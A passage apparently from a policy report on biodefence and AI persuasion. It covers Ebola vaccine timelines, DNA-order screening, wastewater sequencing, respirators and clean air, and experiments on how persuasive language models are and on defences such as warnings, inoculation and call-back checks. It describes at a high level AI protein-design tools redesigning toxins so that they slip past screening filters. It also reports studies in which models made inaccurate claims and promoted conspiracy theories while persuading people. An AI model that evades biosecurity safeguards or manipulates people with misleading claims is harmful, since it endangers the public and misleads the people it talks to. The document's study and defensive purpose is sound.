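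Confirmed Ebola cases in Congo rose from 896 on 17 June (WHO, 2026) to 3,605 on 30 July (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026), doubling about every three weeks. The total passed 7,200 by 13 September, when there was still no licensed vaccine, and 12,100 by 30 November, with about 6,000 deaths. Between those last two dates, cases grew at a rate that would double them about every 100 days. The Oxford vaccine can't explain the slowdown, because nobody in Congo received it before 30 November. Isolation of patients and changes in behaviour probably explain some of it, though limits on testing may also hide cases.

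### How far does Ebola resemble a deliberate release?

The agencies that run the 100 Days Mission intend it for both natural and engineered outbreaks. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), written with CEPI and RAND Europe, discusses how armed forces and health agencies could cooperate against "natural or engineered biological risks". Much of what went wrong in Congo could also go wrong after a biological attack. The standard test might miss the pathogen, there might be no vaccine, and frightened people might distrust the doctors.

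But Ebola is in some ways an easy case. It spreads mainly through direct contact with the body fluids of people who are ill, which is why cases doubled every three weeks rather than every five days. At that rate, cases multiply about 27-fold in 100 days. An airborne pathogen could multiply them far more. Vaccine developers had also worked on Ebola's virus family for more than a decade, whereas an attacker might use a pathogen from a family on which no such work had been done. Attackers could also strike again, and they might have altered the pathogen so that existing vaccines or drugs failed.

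In other ways, Congo was a harder place to respond to an outbreak than a rich country under attack might be. A large city in Europe would have better laboratories, no militias, and a government able to spend billions immediately, as several did in 2020. The first half of the Bundibugyo timeline is therefore probably a fair guide to how soon a vaccine could reach volunteers when the virus family is familiar, but a poor one to how many people would be infected by then.

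### Where AI saves time, and where it doesn't

AI can help recognise an outbreak by searching health records and news reports for unusual clusters of illness. In Ituri, ten days passed between the first alert and the confirmation, though the laboratory needed only about a day once it had the samples. Software could have helped if it had prompted someone to send samples sooner, but a field test that detected Bundibugyo would have helped more.

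Design offers the least time to save, although it is the stage where people expect most from AI. Moderna and its government partners designed their COVID-19 vaccine in two days in 2020 because earlier work on related coronaviruses had shown them which part of the virus to target. Finding the target could take much longer for an unfamiliar virus family, so AI might save weeks or months there. IPPS reports that AI is improving the choice of vaccine targets. AI can also do much of this work before an outbreak, for example by helping to fill the library of prototype vaccines that the 100-day plan requires. IPPS warns that such design tools could also make it easier to create dangerous pathogens.

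The gain could be larger for drugs, because discovering a new one usually takes years. AI can look for existing medicines that might work against a new disease, and these already have safety data. But someone still has to test them in patients. In Congo, the drugs were available within weeks, and the results are not expected before December.

Animal tests depend on a small number of secure laboratories. CEPI at first had trouble finding enough capacity for Bundibugyo. Computer models may eventually replace some of these tests, but regulators would first need evidence that the models' predictions are accurate.

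The best-measured time saving from AI is in checking and correcting trial data. In 2020, Pfizer used AI to do this within 22 hours of the last entry, instead of the usual three to six weeks. This saved at least 20 days, in which infections that double every week would grow about sevenfold. Other companies can do the same, but once this step takes less than a day, speeding it up further saves little time.

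The trial itself is much harder to speed up. A full immune response takes two to three weeks to appear, and investigators in the Congo drug trial follow each patient for 28 days. To measure effectiveness, a trial also needs some participants to catch the disease. If one in 50 unvaccinated contacts falls ill, investigators have to follow 1,000 of them to see about 20 cases, and no analysis can make those cases happen sooner. Those cases may never occur if the outbreak ends early. In 2022 Uganda received an experimental vaccine against another Ebola virus, but the outbreak ended before anyone could use it (Sabin Vaccine Institute, 2024).

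AI could save the most time by finding an early sign of protection that would let regulators skip the wait for Phase III. CEPI hopes that computer modelling will help to find such signs. A reliable one could have cut about four months from the Covid-19 timeline, far more than faster design could. But scientists can confirm a sign only with data from vaccinated people who were later exposed to the disease, so they would need to have confirmed one for a related virus before the outbreak.

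AI can help write and check the documents needed for authorisation, but Covid-19 reviews already took less than a month. Software can spot manufacturing faults and plan deliveries of raw materials, but King found that a lack of trained staff, scarce ingredients and the difficulty of making the same product in many factories held developers back. Even with a familiar technology, two weeks may be close to the shortest practical time for making the first doses.

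Public refusal can cancel out the time saved at every other stage. Placide Mbala, joint leader of the drug trial in Congo, told Reuters that rumours that doctors were using patients as guinea pigs slowed enrolment at first. People became more willing when they saw fewer coffins leaving the treatment centres. Attacks on health workers still hamper the response. Doctors Without Borders has asked for any vaccine that works to be priced close to the cost of production, so that Congo can afford it.

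The published record of the outbreak gives little sign that AI has changed these timelines yet. CEPI's briefing on the first 100 days credits reusable vaccine technologies, earlier research and laboratories that were already under contract, and doesn't mention AI. Researchers may have used AI without anyone reporting it. But the slow part was the 129 days between the first volunteer and the trial of effectiveness, which better design tools would have done little to shorten.

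### The money for mRNA vaccines

While governments were endorsing the 100-day goal, the largest funder was withdrawing from mRNA vaccines, one of the technologies best suited to it. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections like Covid-19 and flu. That is a weak reason to give up the technology. The vaccines do prevent infection much less well than severe illness, but King cites estimates that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines together prevented more than 7 million deaths by the end of 2021.

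Some money has since come from elsewhere. CEPI has committed up to $58.5 million to Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine, according to Moderna (2026). It had earlier promised up to $54 million for the final trial of the company's pandemic flu vaccine, which the department had also stopped supporting. Together these sums are worth less than a quarter of the 22 cancelled projects and pay for only two vaccines. The US State Department is among the backers of CEPI's Bundibugyo programme, so the United States hasn't withdrawn completely.

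The loss would matter more if mRNA were the only fast technology. Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine, which uses a harmless virus to carry its instructions, reached volunteers about a week before Moderna's mRNA vaccine and was also the first to enter the trial in Congo. But nobody knows yet whether either vaccine works, and with fewer technologies in development there are fewer alternatives if the first one fails.

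## Which biological defences can be in place before an attack?

Developers can't finish a vaccine until they know which pathogen it has to stop, but some protections can be ready before an attack. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax bacteria in the United States, infecting 22 people and killing five, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts. Doctors already had antibiotics that worked against anthrax, and 32,000 people took them as a precaution. But anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so doctors didn't have to treat people faster than the disease spread.

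A standing defence is protection that is in place before an attack and doesn't depend on knowing the exact threat. It can help a great deal against a contagious pathogen even if it is far from perfect. In the earlier example, ten infections double every five days and reach about 10 million in 100 days. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others and standing defences prevent 30% of those transmissions, the ten infections grow to only about 8,400 in that time. If the defences prevent half, the outbreak stops growing.

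### How DNA companies screen orders

The earliest of these defences, screening DNA orders, is meant to keep an attacker from making the pathogen or toxin. A laboratory that needs a gene usually sends the sequence to a company that makes DNA to order and delivers it within days. Before making the DNA, many companies use software to compare the order with sequences from known toxins and pathogens. If the software flags a match, staff can investigate the order and the customer before deciding whether to fill it.

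The screening software needs a good list of dangerous sequences, but governments' lists are not organised by sequence. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, therefore compiles a shared database, and in 2025 it set up a separate body to agree on what screening should catch, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

### The AI-redesigned proteins

Screening by similarity can miss a toxin whose sequence has been changed, because a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into much the same shape. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder whether AI tools for designing proteins could change a toxin's sequence enough to evade the screening software while preserving its shape. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tried this on a computer with the poison ricin, and two large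 DNA suppliers confirmed that the redesigned versions got past their filters.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025) then tested the idea on a larger scale with suppliers and the makers of screening software. They generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. One tool caught only about 23% of the redesigned proteins, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

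Most vendors then updated their software. After the update, the average detection rate across all the variants was 72%, according to eWeek. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports 97%, but only for the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original protein. These variants matter most, since a toxin that doesn't work is harmless, and the updated tools still missed about 3% of them.

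Nobody made any of these proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been toxic. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out that getting from a sequence to a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. The study therefore found a gap in the screening but didn't show that anyone could have used it to cause harm.

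### Was this like a software patch?

The researchers borrowed their procedure from cybersecurity. They told only people who could help about the weakness, and published once suppliers had the fix. Horvitz imagined screening tools that would update regularly in the background, as Windows does.

But the repair took 10 months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. That is slow for software, and almost as long as the first Covid-19 vaccine took. Much of that time went into working out how to test the tools and whom to trust with the results, so the next repair could be faster. Installing the update was probably easier than for most software, because it had to reach DNA companies rather than millions of computer owners.

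A software patch can also remove a flaw completely, whereas a screening tool only catches a larger share of dangerous orders. That is less worrying than it sounds if an attacker needs several orders. If each has a 3% chance of passing and the chances are independent, two dangerous orders both pass only about once in 1,100 attempts, and the supplier of a flagged order has the customer's details. (The chances may not be independent, because a design method that fools the software once may fool it again.)

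A single DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders could endanger everyone, whereas an unpatched computer mainly endangers its owner.

In a harder test, two of the four updated tools held up without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless predicts that this kind of screening will become less effective as design tools improve. Screening can therefore be in place before an attack, but it needs constant maintenance. Developers are working on software that would predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, but none of it is ready for use.

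### Screening rules in late 2026

In the United States, screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a review posted by the research institute RAND, traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The review describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government.

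The latest step is a national policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks.

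To qualify, suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also test the software by trying to trick it. Previously, the government relied largely on suppliers' assurances. New desktop machines must run only jobs that approved software has authorised. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

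The policy leaves large gaps because it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it also doesn't cover desktop machines already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

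The rule has also taken much longer than the technical repair. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the previous framework. The new policy takes full effect 29 months later, in October 2027, and a future president could reverse it.

Congress could close the gap for private buyers by passing either of two bipartisan bills, or a combination of them. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers also have a commercial reason to support it, because firms that screen currently compete with firms that save money by not screening.

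*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Hopkins suggests that American rules might spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to follow them. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only in its own country would not have this reason to comply.

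Governments can also restrict risky experiments. A White House policy of July 2026 treats some research as too dangerous to pursue and makes researchers, institutions and funders responsible for assessing the risks of the rest, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). These rules may prevent accidents, but terrorists will ignore them.

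### Looking for unknown pathogens in sewage

If prevention fails, detecting the outbreak early can still save time. Infected people often shed the pathogen into the sewers, sometimes before they feel ill. Most wastewater programmes test for particular diseases. In 2022, for example, British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered vaccines to almost a million children, although nobody was known to have been paralysed.

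Metagenomic sequencing can detect a new virus, unlike a test for a specific virus such as polio, because it reads all the genetic material in a sample. Software then searches for anything unfamiliar, such as a sequence that becomes more common every week. The method can also be used on patients. Chinese scientists used it to identify the Covid-19 virus in fluid from patients' lungs, but only after doctors had noticed an unusual pneumonia. In Congo, the standard field test missed Bundibugyo virus, whereas sequencing didn't require anyone to guess the right species first.

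Sewage is harder to search because almost all the genetic material in it comes from harmless microbes, food and people. Suppose one in every 10 million fragments comes from the new virus when 1% of a city's residents are infected. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will then see about 100 from the virus. If only 0.01% of residents are infected, it will see about one, which is easy to miss.

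Reading ten times as many fragments lets the laboratory find the virus when a tenth as many people are infected. If infections double every five days, that is about 17 days earlier, but the sequencing costs roughly ten times as much. The extra days are most valuable when a pathogen spreads unnoticed for weeks. If a virus makes people seriously ill within days, hospitals may see many cases before the laboratory detects it in sewage.

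A city that already collects wastewater samples could add sequencing within months, but a new national network takes longer. The American programme started in September 2020 and took about two years to reach more than 1,000 sites. Many places, including much of rural Congo, have no sewers to sample. An early warning prevents infections only if officials act on it, and they may hesitate to act on an unfamiliar sequence when there are no sick patients.

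### Respirators

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air its wearer breathes. The common N95 type catches at least 95% of the particles in a standard test. Some air leaks around the edges, so American workplace safety regulators assume that a well-fitted one cuts exposure only tenfold. The filter works the same way whichever virus the particles carry.

There is less evidence about how well respirators prevent infections in practice. In a trial with about 1,000 health workers in four countries, those given N95 respirators caught Covid-19 slightly less often than those given surgical masks, but the difference could easily have been chance. Some participants were probably infected at home, where they wore neither. Handing out respirators may therefore achieve little if people take them off, but the trial is weak evidence about how well respirators work when people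 keep them on.

Respirators can protect people within days if they are already stored nearby, but in early 2020 they mostly weren't. American officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks in a year, and the national stockpile held about 1% of that.

Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would make a stockpile more practical. Suppose a country wants to protect 50 million essential workers for 100 days. If each worker uses one disposable respirator a day, the country needs 5 billion of them, which would cost $2.5 billion at 50 cents each. Giving each worker one reusable respirator at $30 would cost $1.5 billion, plus spare filters, and the stockpile would take up much less space. Either way, the government would have to check the stock and replace expired items, possibly for decades, without knowing whether anyone would ever need them.

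### Cleaner indoor air

Unlike a respirator, cleaner air protects everyone in a room without their having to put anything on. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and filtration passes indoor air through a material that traps particles. If a room's air changes once an hour and a filter adds the equivalent of five more changes, the steady concentration of infectious particles falls to about a sixth, assuming that the air mixes well and nothing else removes the particles. Cleaner air makes less difference when two people are talking face to face.

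Far-ultraviolet lamps shine light into an occupied room, where it damages the proteins and genetic material of airborne microbes. Conventional germicidal ultraviolet can harm skin and eyes, so installers usually aim it above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, and the dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears on the eye absorb most of it. The lamps produce some ozone, an irritant, so rooms still need ventilation.

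All three clearly remove microbes from the air. On a Covid-19 ward in Cambridge, researchers detected the virus in the air when portable filters were off but not when they were on. In a room-sized chamber at the University of Leeds, far-ultraviolet lamps cut airborne bacteria by about 98%.

Whether this prevents enough infections is less certain. In an Italian region, classrooms with good mechanical ventilation had far fewer Covid-19 cases than others, but schools with such systems may have differed in other ways. The older evidence on ultraviolet light is mixed. During a measles epidemic in Philadelphia in 1941, about 13% of susceptible children in classrooms with lamps fell ill, compared with 54% in those without. Later trials elsewhere were disappointing, perhaps because the children also met in places without lamps, such as school buses.

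The buses show why coverage matters. If half of all transmission happens in public buildings and cleaner air prevents 60% of that, total transmission falls by 30%. That reduction, the same as in the example at the start of this section, would be very valuable, but people would still infect each other at home.

Portable air filters are the fastest option. A country with a million classrooms could put two $200 units in each for $400 million, and might do so within a year if factories had enough capacity. It would then have to keep paying for electricity and replacement filters. Far-ultraviolet lamps often cost several hundred dollars or more, and manufacturers make far fewer of them, so equipping most public buildings would probably take years. Better ventilation often requires building work, which owners tend to put off until a renovation. These measures also reduce colds and flu, so they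 bring some benefit even if no attack comes.

### The plans of 2026

Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds AI as the sixteenth priority in the commission's long-running programme of biodefence technologies. It calls for AI to watch for outbreaks in people, animals and plants, for tools that trace where a pathogen came from, and for screening that adapts to new threats. (The original fifteen priorities include better protective equipment and buildings that suppress transmission.)

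The commission overstates the screening study's findings, though. It says each redesigned protein "retained its function", which nobody tested, and it leaves out the update that fixed most of the weakness. Its broader conclusion that no single measure can close every gap doesn't depend on either point. Gronvall also calls screening only one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

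OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) promises to give vetted defenders access to its biology models, which they could use to develop drugs and vaccines, interpret metagenomic data and plan responses. It mentions respirators and clean-air technologies only briefly, and contains no budget or deadlines. The plan also promotes OpenAI's own products, so it emphasises work that a model can do, which might include helping to design a better air filter but not installing one in a school.

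### Do these defences take away the attacker's advantage?

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that engineered pathogens favour the attacker because a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Defences that work against any airborne pathogen avoid this problem because nobody has to develop anything after the attack. They also lose less effectiveness than screening as AI improves. An attacker who alters a virus to evade a vaccine gains no advantage against a filter, which traps particles regardless of their genes.

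This reply is good, but it applies only where the defences exist and people use them. Few buildings have far-ultraviolet lamps, and most countries couldn't quickly give every essential worker a respirator. Cleaning the air also does little against a pathogen that spreads through touch, food or insects. For now, the attacker's advantage seems real, though it results partly from decisions not to build these defences.

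Even if governments built these defences, they might not be enough. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, defences have to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of transmissions to make an outbreak shrink. That means preventing more than half of them when R is 2, but over 90% for measles, where R is often put at 12 to 18. Clean air alone is very unlikely to prevent 90% of transmissions. But combined with respirators and people staying at home, it might slow such an outbreak enough to keep hospitals and food supplies working until a vaccine arrives.

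The most useful evidence for settling the question would come from a large trial that cleaned the air in most of the shared spaces of whole towns, including buses and workplaces, and counted infections instead of microbes. If transmission fell by half, the case for the defender would be much stronger, while a fall of 5% would suggest that most infections happen elsewhere. Governments could also release harmless genetic markers into sewers without telling the laboratories, and measure how long they take to notice. A surprise exercise could show how many hospital and power-plant workers have a fitted respirator within three days.

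Evidence about attacks will remain weaker than evidence about defences. Nobody can responsibly make a more contagious pathogen to find out how high R could go, so governments have to decide how much protection to build without knowing the worst they might face.

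## Which defences against AI persuasion work, and how long do they last?

Most defences against persuasion wear off because they depend on what people remember or notice while someone is trying to convince them. A respirator, by contrast, keeps for years and works even if its wearer has forgotten why. Organisations can protect particular decisions for longer with rules about who has to agree, but no such rule covers what the public believes.

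### How persuasive are the models?

The best measurements come from two sets of experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg of AISI and the University of Oxford. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. In each conversation, one of 19 language models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the models raised their agreement by about 9 points on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

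The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The instruction to use facts also made the models less accurate, and in one version of GPT-4o the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

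A persuader doesn't need the largest models either. Hackenburg and his colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

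| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The AI's lead seems to come from the volume of its writing, since it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Participants also rarely noticed falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

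In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. When the donation group received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. A single conversation is therefore a much bigger threat to decisions made the same day than to opinions months later. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the experiments did not test this.

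### Labels that disclose AI authorship

The simplest defence is to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading, as the European Union's AI Act requires for some content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

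The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made no detectable difference to how much their support changed. Given the margin of error, the label could have reduced the increase by up to about 1.7 points compared with no label, less than a fifth of the effect.

This may be because the messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers can find convincing whoever the author is. Similarly, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that conversations with an AI still reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories when they thought the AI was human.

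Some earlier experiments suggested the opposite. In one described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), participants judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in opinion, which is better evidence because people can call an argument weak and still be swayed by it.

Their experiment is also limited because it dates from July 2024, used fixed messages, and concerned policies on which few people had firm views. Labels may still be worth having for the sake of honesty, but the evidence that they protect people against persuasion is poor.

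### Warnings shown before a conversation

A warning works better, at least for a few minutes. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), some participants read a short text before chatting with an AI that would try to change their minds. The text explained that language models can sound confident while being wrong, that someone may have instructed them to persuade, and that they may present only one side.

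Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by about 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). One experiment used GPT-4.1 and the other used Grok 4.5. Some participants were also told which side the AI would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection. The warning did not measurably reduce people's trust in AI in general.

One plausible reason the warning worked and the labels didn't is that the warning gave people a reason to doubt what they read, whereas a label only identifies the author. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different issues, and only the warning was tested against a chatbot that could reply. The warning study has also not yet been peer reviewed.

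The study measured opinions straight after the conversation, so it cannot show how long the protection lasts. A platform could repeat the warning before every chat, although users might stop reading it, as they do with cookie notices. The bigger difficulty is that a fraudster who runs his own chatbot won't display a warning, so the people he targets need to remember what they learned elsewhere.

### Inoculation and its boosters

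Psychologists call this kind of advance training inoculation. It warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example and explains the trick. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested how long its effect lasts in five experiments with 11,759 people.

In the first experiment, participants read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Those who had just read an inoculation text resisted the petition better than the control group, by 0.74 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary). This advantage fell to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. For participants who read the text again on about the eighth day, it was 0.48 on day 29, although the difference between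 reading the text once and twice could be due to chance.

An online game in which players spread fake news started equally strong, at 0.78, but its effect was no longer clear after nine days. A short video about manipulative emotional language had a smaller effect, 0.30, and kept 78% of it for a month. Participants kept the full effect if they also watched a reminder of how the trick works. A reminder that only stressed the danger of misinformation did little. How much people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they were.

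After a month, the text had lost about 60% of its effect, roughly the same share as GPT-4o's persuasion lost in the 2025 experiments. The two studies measured different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But even if both effects fade equally fast, a persuader can choose when to act, so the defender has to keep renewing everyone's protection. Showing 50 million adults one booster video a month would take 600 million viewings a year. A campaign of similar videos in Germany received about 42 million views.

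Inoculation may also target the wrong technique. The video teaches viewers to notice emotional language, but the models in Hackenburg's experiments persuaded people mainly by making many apparently factual claims. Someone trained to distrust outrage might still trust a calm chatbot that makes 37 such claims. Texts about one specific falsehood seem to protect people more strongly, but a government would have to guess the falsehood in advance, just as vaccine developers have to guess at an unknown pathogen.

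### Detecting AI text and accounts

Readers are poor at recognising AI text. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of those who saw no label thought a human had written the message, and only 31% thought an AI had.

Detection software can do better, but it makes mistakes. A detector that OpenAI released in 2023 caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and the company withdrew it within six months. Newer tools are probably much more accurate, but they could still block many innocent posts. Suppose a social network receives 10 million posts a day, 2% of them from AI accounts trying to manipulate people. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 180,000 manipulative posts and 98,000 innocent ones. AI authorship also doesn't show bad intent, since many people use a chatbot to tidy up the wording of their own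 opinions.

Platforms can instead look at how accounts behave, for example whether hundreds of them share a payment card or always post within seconds of each other. This works even if each account writes in its own style. Removing an account stops it from reaching new people, but the operator can open another. Removal also doesn't change the minds of people the account has already persuaded.

The 2026 experiments also suggest a defence that doesn't require anyone to detect AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, its effect fell by about 4 points, or 30%. They did this to find out why the AI was winning, but a messaging service could set similar limits for all its users. An AI posing as a human would have to slow down anyway. Such limits would annoy honest users who write long messages, and they wouldn't stop an AI from holding thousands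 of slow conversations at once.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) explores another defence, in which agents monitor a chat for manipulative patterns and help the user resist them. This could help when a chatbot lies or applies pressure. Manipulation would be harder to detect if every statement were true but the chatbot had left out facts that supported the other side.

### Proof of origin for images and recordings

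Another approach is to prove that a photograph or recording is genuine. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others developed a standard for this called C2PA. A camera or editing program that uses it attaches a signed record of where a file came from and what has happened to it. The record contains a hash of the file, like the ones in Anthropic's ledger, so the hash no longer matches if someone alters the file.

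The signed record doesn't rely on people's memory, and it works however good the fakes become. But taking a screenshot removes it, and some websites strip it when people upload a file. As long as most genuine pictures carry no record, a missing one doesn't show that a picture is fake. Getting the system into enough cameras, phones and websites takes years, as does adopting memory-safe languages or improving ventilation.

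It also addresses only a small part of the problem. The experiments above used only text, not fake images. A signature can prove that a newspaper published an article, but not that the article is true or gives both sides.

### Using AI to correct false beliefs

AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory explained why, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

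*Science* later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that the authors had found the screening rules applied inconsistently in the paper and their analysis. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main results held, and the primary analyses included 2,044 believers.

Follow-up experiments support the finding. *Just the facts* reports that the effect held in most of eight variations of the conversation. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues got a similar result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. But several of these studies share authors, so a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence than another variation.

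*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. A five-turn conversation with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the event while investigators were still trying to understand it. Designing a response can therefore take only days. Getting it to the people who need it is harder, because believers in a conspiracy theory don't usually go looking for a chatbot to correct them.

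An AI correcting a false belief doesn't seem to have much of an advantage over one promoting it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. A GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. Participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger. However, very large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against the theory.

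The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. This is the best evidence that people can reverse the effects of AI persuasion, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the correction came immediately, from people who knew exactly which lies the AI had told. Outside a laboratory, somebody would first have to find out that the conversation had happened.

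In the last of these experiments, participants also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguing for it had a much smaller effect on posts, even where it had changed participants' private beliefs. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of false beliefs.

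### Winning over one person with access

An attacker who wants to change an election has to influence many people a little, but one who wants money or a password may need to convince only one person. There are better defences against the second kind of attack.

In early 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with several apparent colleagues, all of them AI-generated imitations. A call-back check could have prevented this. Under this check, an employee who is asked to make an unusual payment first ends the call and phones the finance director on a number the company already has on file. The check doesn't depend on spotting a fake, so it still works as fakes improve.

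Call-backs confirm who is making a request, but not whether the request is sensible. A real finance director may make a bad request because a chatbot has persuaded them to. Two-person approval helps because the attacker has to persuade a second person as well.

Suppose an attacker can approach 200 employees and has a 1% chance of persuading each of them to make a payment. If any employee can pay alone, the attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If a second person must approve every payment, and the attacker also has a 1% chance of persuading that person, the chance of success falls to 2%. As with Lohn's layers of computer security, this assumes that the two chances are independent. If the second person approves half of all requests without reading them because a colleague has already signed, the attacker's chance rises to 63%.

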